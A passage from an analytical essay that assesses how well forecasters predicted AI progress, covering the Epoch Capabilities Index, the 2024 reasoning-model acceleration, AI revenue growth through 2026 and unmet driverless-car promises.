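There is also some evidence of inertia. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's extrapolations of past trends. The superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by between 6.4% and 11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34% to 91%. Spending doubles in 6.6 years at 11% a year and in 2.4 years at 34%. The superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than in the past. These forecasts are closer to no change than to a continued trend. Someone who took part in both exercises suspected a simpler form of inertia at Hypermind, where less informed forecasters may have stayed close to the current scores because the website displayed them.

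A general bias towards the status quo cannot fully explain the forecasters' errors, because it would have made their forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture too cautious, and those were too optimistic. If such a bias played a part, it affected the AI forecasts in particular. Forecasters may have thought that spending could not keep growing so fast, or they may have distrusted claims about AI more than claims about clean energy, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

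Four questions are also a small sample. Suppose each probability in the table is the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. If the four results were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models drove all four. If every result depended on a single underlying pace of progress, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The right figure for each group lies between these extremes. The superforecasters' probabilities look too low even at 1 in 43, but the experts could have been unlucky.

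It was also unclear before Minerva that forecasters underestimated AI. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cited by the foundation Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 separate questions to tell consistently good forecasters from the rest, so even all 38 questions are too few to rank individuals reliably. The tournament's next group of questions does not resolve until 2030.

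Todd reviewed newer forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress again, with superforecasters again further off. Bad luck is therefore a less convincing explanation for the 2022 results.

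## Reasoning models in 2024

The contest and tournament questions on AI in 2021 and 2022 mostly concerned single benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers AI progress more broadly, shows a structural break in 2024. Around that time OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

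### What a point on the index means

The ECI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its formula, from Ho and colleagues, compares a model's capability with each benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the calculation uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date or the computing power that went into it. Each model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch reports the range of plausible values for each model as an average and a 90% interval.

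The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. A point adds more to the score on some benchmarks than on others, because it multiplies the odds of success by e^*α*, where *α* is the benchmark's slope. Epoch compares two equally difficult benchmarks. ARC-AGI consists of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, and in WeirdML models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

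| Benchmark | Slope *α* | Expected score at ECI 140 | At 145 | At 150 | Points needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 39% | 49% | 59% | about 35 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 25% | 48% | 72% | about 13 |

Index points are easier to interpret when converted to the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 6 points a year means a doubling every ten months, and 14 points a year means one about every four months.

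Even old models' scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds new data and refits the index. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates the scores. A single number also doesn't show differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored 166 overall in autumn 2026, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering.

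### The year after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it scores 126.2 on the index. Nearly a year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead with 126.5. A gain of 0.3 points is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, since the 90% intervals run from 121 to 130 for GPT-4 and from 122 to 129 for Claude 3 Opus. No model since has held the record for as long as GPT-4 did. Many researchers came to believe that capabilities were levelling off, according to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*

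The standstill depended heavily on its start and end points. Epoch AI later fitted a line through the record-setting non-reasoning models. GPT-4 was about 3 points above that line and Claude 3 Opus nearly 3 points below it, so a steady trend with a strong model followed by a weak one would look much the same. Models behind the leader were also still improving. Meta's best model went from 109.7 in February 2023 to 122.6 in April 2024. This showed that the methods still worked, but it is only weak evidence about the frontier, because catching up is usually easier than leading.

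The record score began rising again before any reasoning model came out. GPT-4o reached 128.8 in May 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June. GPT-4.5, the last model that Epoch counts as non-reasoning, scored 137.6 in February 2025. The top score among non-reasoning models rose 0.3 points in the year before Claude 3 Opus and 11.1 in the year after it. Epoch's average of 6 points a year for these models covers both periods.

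### o1 and o3

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Of the two, o1-mini scored higher on the index, at 136.6. That was 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released twelve weeks earlier, a gain that would have taken more than a year at the old average rate. The full o1 reached 142.7 in December, and o3 reached 147.1 in April 2025.

Gains on individual tests were larger. When OpenAI announced o1, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In December 2024, four months before releasing o3, it announced that an early version had scored 76% on ARC-AGI, and 88% with far more computation, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems commissioned by Epoch, OpenAI reported 25% for o3, while earlier models had solved less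 than 2%. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it, so part of the announced gain came from a different model or more computation per problem.

ARC-AGI also makes progress look more sudden than it was. Given its difficulty of 145.4 and the slope in the table, a model at 130 on the index should score about 4%, a model at o1's level 36%, and a model at o3's level 59%. The gain from o1 to o3 is only 4.4 index points, about a quarter of the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3, but it raises the expected score by 23 percentage points.

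### Eight curves and four measures

The most thorough test for a break is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. The researchers compared how well different curves would have predicted later scores on four measures of capability:

- the ECI, with an added result for GPT-3.5 that extends it back to March 2022;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which turns steady doubling into a straight line;
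- a mathematics index, built from the hardest MATH problems, FrontierMath and several competition-style tests;
- an index built from the second version of WeirdML.

They fitted eight curves to each measure, where *t* is time and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | constant |
| Separate lines | one line for reasoning models, one for the rest | constant for each kind of model |
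| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to include the bend | changes once or never |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | rises at a speed that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^*ct* | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
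| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*) | becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

A flexible curve can always fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, the researchers first fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. They then added the next observation, refitted the curves, and repeated this until the data ran out, a procedure called *expanding-window validation*. They measured errors over several horizons but chose in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months.

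They also prepared the data in four ways, using only record-setting models, only the main releases of three large companies, the best score available on each day, or a line between consecutive records. The last method prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held for all four.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, progress clearly sped up relative to a single straight line, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study is much stronger evidence that progress sped up than of the new trend's shape. With separate lines the new pace stays constant, whereas with an exponential curve it keeps rising.

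The winning curve benefits from hindsight, even with the validation. The procedure excluded later scores from each fit, but the researchers chose the eight curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived. Hardly anyone in June 2024 would have included a separate line for such models. The three measures also aren't independent, because mathematics benchmarks contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index.

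A single trend line predicted progress on WeirdML best, with no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

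The three measures that did speed up lean heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, so the subjects suit reinforcement learning, and companies have tried to improve their models there. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. High ECI scores don't guarantee success at such tasks either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from Epoch's staff, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard for an employee.

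### Two forecasts for June 2026

The two paces produce forecasts 14 points apart in less than two years. Suppose a forecaster starts from o1-mini's score of 136.6 in September 2024 and predicts the record for 9 June 2026, 1.74 years later. The forecast is 136.6 + 10.4 = 147 at the old pace of 6 points a year, and 136.6 + 24.3 = 161 at 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. The old-pace forecast was more than 15 points too low, and a no-change forecast was about 26 points too low.

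The success of the faster pace is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI estimated the 14 points a year from data that include Claude Fable 5. Epoch's earlier estimate, which used data up to December 2025, is a fairer test. It put the new pace at 15.5 points a year. Starting from that month's record of 155.1, this pace gives a forecast of 162.7 for June 2026, which was almost exactly right. The pace from before the break, which Epoch then put at 8.3 points a year, gives 159.2. So by the end of 2025, extrapolating the trend worked well again, provided the forecaster used the trend since the break.

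### Why the break date moves between April and October

The December 2025 ECI data covered 149 models, of which 17 set a record. Epoch fitted two connected line segments to the data and tried 5,000 dates for the bend, of which 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The BIC fell from 50.4 with a single line to 47.0 with the bend, which is moderate evidence for a break. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also found a bend in METR's time horizons in October 2024, with progress 40% faster afterwards. The first reasoning models came out between the two bend dates, but after the end of the ECI's 90% interval.

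Part of the gap probably comes from forcing the two segments to meet. If scores jumped in September 2024, a connected line can't reproduce the jump and has to start climbing earlier. Epoch's newer, separate lines show how large this effect can be. When o1-mini came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for other models, and it rises 7.8 points a year faster. If both lines are extended backwards, they cross 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A connected fit to such data would put the bend months before the first reasoning model, even if nothing had changed until that model appeared.

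There may also have been a real change in the spring, because non-reasoning models started to improve quickly after Claude 3 Opus. Epoch notes that, within a few months, developers increased the computation used for each answer, used more reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. Some of these changes could have improved both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

METR's series steepens later, with no large jump in September. OpenAI's o1-preview had a time horizon of 22 minutes, barely above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 19. In October an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 30 minutes. The steep rise came afterwards, to 39 minutes with o1 in December and 91 with o3 the following April. The data show that progress sped up at some point in 2024, but not in which month.

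### What a forecaster could have known at the time

A break may not be detectable until after its estimated date. Epoch's first analysis placed the break in April 2024. The record then was 127.6, only 1.4 points above GPT-4's score from more than a year earlier, so a forecaster who expected slow progress at the time was reading the evidence correctly.

Some research had hinted that spending more computation on each answer would help. In 2022, Google's Minerva did better when it attempted a problem many times and gave its most common answer. In August 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that a small model given extra computation while answering could beat a model 14 times its size on some mathematics problems. These results made a jump more plausible, but forecasters could not tell from them when a company would turn the idea into a much better product.

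The release of o1-preview and o1-mini in September was the first strong signal. Forecasters could not have used the ECI at the time, because GPT-5, one of its two fixed points, was not released until eleven months later. If a forecaster had known the scores, a line through the five models that had set records by June 2024 would have risen by 2.3 points a year and predicted 129.2 for mid-September, with a 90% interval from 125.6 to 132.8. o1-mini scored 136.6, well above this interval. The interval is too narrow because it ignores the uncertainty in the scores themselves. Epoch's range for the next non-reasoning model allows for this uncertainty and uses data up to February 2025. The table compares that range with the scores of the three reasoning models, extending it slightly beyond its last date for o3.

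| Model | Release | ECI | Old trend on that date | 90% range for a non-reasoning model | Points above old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 127–138 | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 129–139 | 8.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 131–141 | 10.7 |

By this stricter standard, o1-mini could still have been a lucky model on the old trend, but o1 could not. The widening gap also helps distinguish a level shift from a change in slope. If there had been only a one-time jump of 4 points in September, o1 would have scored about 138 and o3 about 140.

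Other companies soon had similar results, which made it less likely that OpenAI had simply built one good model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored 139.7, at the upper limit of the old range. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed that limit in February with 141.8.

A forecaster therefore had reason to suspect a break in September 2024, and good evidence of a jump by December and of a faster pace by April 2025. The detection delay was five to twelve months from Epoch's estimated date of April 2024, or at most seven months from the first reasoning model. OpenAI's September announcement could have shortened the delay, because it included charts showing that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think. Those charts gave forecasters a reason to expect further gains that a single high score could not.

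### The sigmoid hypothesis

A faster pace may not last. Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a *sigmoid* fits METR's data at least as well as continued exponential growth does. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until its *inflection point*, then slows and levels off. METR had reported an inflection point far in the future, but when Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models, they got 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

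The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. This comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they fitted it to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 20 minutes on a model with a 160-minute horizon adds a lot to the squared error in minutes, but an exponential curve can be wrong by a factor of five about an early model with a horizon of a few seconds and add almost nothing. Both errors were also calculated on the data used to fit the curves, so neither measures how well a curve predicts.

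Their second model includes a mechanism for a plateau. It treats an AI model's time horizon as the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids can keep growing rapidly as one technology takes over from another, but levels off after the last one matures. When they fit the model to METR's data, the inflection point is November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. On this view, only another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning could keep exponential growth going.

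Ge and colleagues don't state a level for the plateau, but the simple sigmoid implies one, because such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. At that point, in June 2025, the leading time horizon was about 100 minutes, so the implied ceiling is about 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and was not among the 15 models, was already 289 minutes. The interval around that estimate runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes, so this one model doesn't rule out a ceiling of 200.

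Later ECI scores are harder to reconcile with a ceiling of 200 minutes. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 scored 12.5 points higher on the index. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling, Claude Fable 5's horizon would be about 13 hours. That conversion dates from 2025 and may no longer hold, but it would have to be badly wrong for the simple sigmoid to still fit. Mathematics scores also show no sign of a plateau in early 2026. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

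The two-part model differs from METR's forecast only from July 2026, and for a while the data seemed to fit the two-part model. No model in Epoch's data of 1 September had beaten Claude Fable 5's score from June. By mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend for reasoning models, though still inside the 90% range. Then GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, when the trend was between 165 and 166. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166.

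Gaps of a point or two between these scores mean little. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 in Lee's comparison to 166 in October, probably because Epoch had refitted the index. Astra's 166 is close to the trend, so the autumn scores are evidence against a plateau but don't show a second acceleration. But they cover only a few months, and a gradual slowdown could take longer to show.

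## The 2025 survey: good forecasts of benchmarks, poor forecasts of revenue

In the winter of 2024–25, soon after the first reasoning models came out, 421 people forecast how AI would progress by the end of 2025. The survey was run by AI Digest, which publishes demonstrations and explanations of AI, and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) lists five questions about benchmarks, four about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its models, one about revenue and one about public concern.

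Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. People with these views seem more likely than most to expect too much change.

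### Five benchmarks

The organisers asked for the best score that any AI system would reach by 31 December 2025 on each of these benchmarks:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1;
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems from public Python projects;
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions;
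- OSWorld, several hundred everyday computer tasks, such as updating a spreadsheet;
- FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Error of median forecast | Error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 25.9 points |
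| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 38.7 points |

The median forecast beat the no-change forecast on every benchmark. It did worst on Cybench, where its error was still less than half that of the no-change forecast.

The comparison flatters the respondents, because some starting scores went out of date while the survey was open. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. A no-change forecast from those scores would have missed by 9.2 and 16.7 points, so on SWE-bench Verified the median forecast was only slightly better. (The organisers did not count o3's 71.7%, which they understood to be the best of five attempts.)

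The FrontierMath forecast was also accurate partly by luck. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered before the o3 announcement and the rest after it. The median of the early forecasts was so low that o3 passed it before 2025 began, and the median of the later ones was slightly too high. Pooling the two groups produced the nearly perfect forecast of 40%.

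### Why extending the trend worked

Respondents had a steep trend to extend, since reasoning models had just raised the pace of progress, and the new pace lasted through 2025. On OSWorld, for example, extending the trend would have predicted a large gain. The best score rose from 12.2% in April 2024 to 24.5% by December. Adding points at the same rate gives a forecast of 43% for the end of 2025, and assuming the ratio of successes to failures keeps growing at the same rate gives 54%. These forecasts are too low by 30 and 19 points, while a forecast of no change is too low by 48.

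A straight-line extrapolation would have overestimated progress on RE-Bench. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released four months apart in 2024, scored 0.39 and 0.61, and a line through those scores reaches about 1.4 by the end of 2025. The actual result was 1.13, though this figure is rough because it covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and other leading models might have scored higher. Epoch AI found that respondents who extrapolated past progress on this benchmark arrived at quite different forecasts. Taking the median of several hundred answers probably cancelled many of these differences.

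Extrapolating from a sudden jump is riskier than extrapolating from a trend. At one stage the 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* expected a score of 65.7% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's analyst had thought 75% a reasonable forecast, and later concluded that he had reacted too strongly to o3. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that scores climb quickly in the middle of the range and that companies train their models specifically for this benchmark. Both points were true, but the score stayed below 90%. *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on this benchmark, predicting 85% by mid-2025 when the best score was 74.5%, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

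Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). Forecasters in general did less well in 2025 than the survey's respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark scores had outpaced most of its panel's near-term expectations.

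### Why respondents missed Cybench

Only a few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Epoch AI found that some had not extrapolated at all and said only that the tasks looked hard. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had managed to set up, or 82%.

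The organisers had also given respondents an outdated starting score of 35% for o1. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, had already measured o1 at 45%. The forecast rise from 35% to 62% triples the ratio of successes to failures. Tripling that ratio from 45% gives 71%, so the outdated score may account for nearly half of the 20-point miss.

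### The revenue forecast

The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. *Annualised revenue*, or run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company's run rate in December is well above its revenue for the year.

Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the full year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion, close to the three companies' actual revenue for the whole year. She writes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she misread the question. But she probably got her number by multiplying the survey's annualised starting figure, so the misreading made little difference. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts,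 nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year.

The starting figure was a bigger problem because most of it was out of date. Of the organisers' $4.7 billion total, $3.6 billion was OpenAI's run rate in August 2024. By December, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. The table applies several growth rates to the old and corrected starting figures.

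| Starting revenue | Growth in 2025 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion | none | $4.7 billion | $25.7 billion |
| $4.7 billion | 3.4 times (the median forecast) | $16 billion | $14.4 billion |
| $6.4 billion | none | $6.4 billion | $24.0 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 2 times | $12.8 billion | $17.6 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3 times | $19.2 billion | $11.2 billion |
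| $6.4 billion | 3.4 times | $21.8 billion | $8.6 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 4.75 times (actual) | $30.4 billion | none |

Actual revenue was 1.9 times the median forecast. The true starting figure was 1.36 times the one in the survey, and the true growth rate was 1.40 times the one the median implies. The product of these two ratios is 1.9, so the old baseline and the underestimated growth contributed about equally to the error. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because it assumes respondents would have multiplied the corrected starting figure by no more than three.

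A careful reader could have come much closer using only the survey's own numbers. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $1.3 billion in October 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, a rate of 3.4 times a year. Extending that rate to December 2025 gives $18.4 billion. Anthropic had gone from $0.1 billion to a projected $1 billion in fifteen months, and the same pace would take it to $6.3 billion. With xAI's $0.1 billion, the total is about $25 billion. This method is easy to choose in hindsight, but it requires only attention to the dates and a separate trend for each company, not foresight about AI.

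The benchmark forecasts also look better than the revenue forecast partly because benchmark scores are percentages, which cannot exceed 100, while revenue has no such limit. Respondents were shown revenue of $4.7 billion and expected it to double 1.8 times. It doubled 2.7 times, so they foresaw about two thirds of the doublings. Benchmark scores can be measured in doublings too, if they are converted to the ratio of successes to failures. Respondents expected that ratio to double 2.2 times on OSWorld, and it doubled 3.0 times. On Cybench they expected 1.6 doublings, and 3.1 occurred. By this measure, the revenue forecast was a little worse than the OSWorld forecast and better than the Cybench one.

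However, respondents were more overconfident on the revenue question than on any other. Some gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained the actual figure, compared with 70% for Cybench and 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasters who could revise their answers eventually caught up with actual revenue. On a Metaculus question about AI companies' revenue, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), an early median was $15.7 billion, almost the same as the survey's. Before the question closed, the estimate had reached $29.9 billion.

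### Public concern and OpenAI's risk levels

Respondents expected too much change in public opinion. Every month the polling firm Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In 2024 about 0.4% gave an answer that Gallup classes as the advancement of computers or technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%, averaged over several months. A no-change forecast would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.4. Respondents who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses or fears about AI safety to alarm the public. *AI 2027* included a similar prediction. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026), by members of the AI Futures Project, called it their biggest predictive error. They suspect that the Gallup question is a poor measure, because AI seems to them much more prominent than it was a year earlier.

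Three questions concerned the risk levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rated dangerous capabilities from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would reach medium and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both did within months. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would reach high, which Epoch AI also counts as having happened. Respondents had doubted that a model could give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating such a threat, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met that condition. The mean Brier score on the three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time.

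That verdict depends heavily on the weapons question. Without that question, the mean score is 0.14, which is fairly good. OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, so the fourth question had no answer.

### Benchmark forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, copied several of the survey's questions. At one stage, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* gave a 73% chance of a score of 170 or more. Cotra's median forecast was 169, almost exactly the sum of the existing record, 154, and the recent yearly gain of 15.5 points. The record was 166 in late October, so at a steady pace it would end the year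 close to her forecast and just short of 170.

Her forecasts of particular abilities were too cautious. In January she expected the longest time horizon that METR measured to rise from just under five hours to 24 by December, but by early March she thought this clearly too low. She also chose ten tasks and estimated AI's chance of managing each by the end of the year, giving five about 80% and five harder ones about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already solved the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game, but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She cautions that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

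### Revenue in 2026

For December 2026, Cotra forecast a combined run rate of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, with a 60% chance that it would fall between $60 billion and $300 billion. She called this roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting figure of $30.5 billion, and five times would have been about $150 billion. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $105 billion by August. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If OpenAI's was still at the $40 billion it passed in August, the two companies' total was already over $120 billion. This sum is approximate because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its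 own share.

Other forecasters expected far less from Anthropic. On Manifold's *Anthropic Revenue in 2026*, a small market, traders at one point put the median for the whole year between $20 billion and $25 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, 45% more than in the second. The two quarters total about $28 billion.

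Part of the surprise comes from adding together the revenue of companies that grow at different rates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives combined growth of 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Combined growth would have sped up even if each company had kept growing at a constant rate, though the result looks like a change in slope. Suppose OpenAI starts at $5.5 billion and grows 3.4 times a year, while Anthropic starts at $0.9 billion and grows 10 times a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.3 times in the first year and 5.5 times in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

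Epoch AI estimated those two growth rates from the companies' past revenue. It also found signs that Anthropic's growth had slowed to sevenfold a year from July 2025, with odds of 7 to 1 in favour of a change in trend under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Anthropic reportedly projected fourfold growth or less for 2026. The table applies each rate to Anthropic's revenue run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025.

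| Assumption | Growth per year | Implied run rate, 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | none | $9 billion |
| Upper end of Anthropic's projection | 4 times | $29 billion |
| Trend since the apparent break | 7 times | $46 billion |
| Whole trend | 10 times | $61 billion |
| Actual | 14 times | $81 billion |

The slowdown that the break test favoured did not last, and a forecaster who relied on it would have done worse than one who kept using the older trend.

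Growth may now really be slowing. You and Bye report that Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion by the end of July, having grown sevenfold in seven months. Over the next three months it rose by only a quarter, to about $81 billion. That is equivalent to growing 2.4 times in a year, well below the 5 to 7 times that *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* assumed in August. Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that growth could slow sharply. But the monthly figures are erratic. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that $10 billion of the increase came in October alone, so the annual rate was 1.7 times in August and September and nearly 5 times in October.

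## Driverless cars, radiologists and freelance work

Although forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, for years they overestimated how soon AI would replace drivers and radiologists. They expected AI to take over each job soon after it showed promise at the main task, but the change came late or took a different form.

### Driverless cars: what companies promised

Between 2015 and 2019, several companies gave dates for a driverless service.

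| Forecast | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy in about three years | Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2015 | In 2018 Teslas still needed an attentive driver |
| Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford, August 2016 | No service, and Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
| Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Almost none in 2021 |
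| A robotaxi service in large cities in 2019 | General Motors, November 2017 | Its subsidiary Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |
| Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the fleet by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo, March 2018 | About 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 |
| "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | None |

In every year from 2015 to 2025, Musk promised some form of full autonomy within three years. A forecaster who bet against each new deadline would have won nearly every time, but could easily have missed when a different company succeeded. Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It was giving 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and 500,000 by March 2026, according to Oh, in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*.

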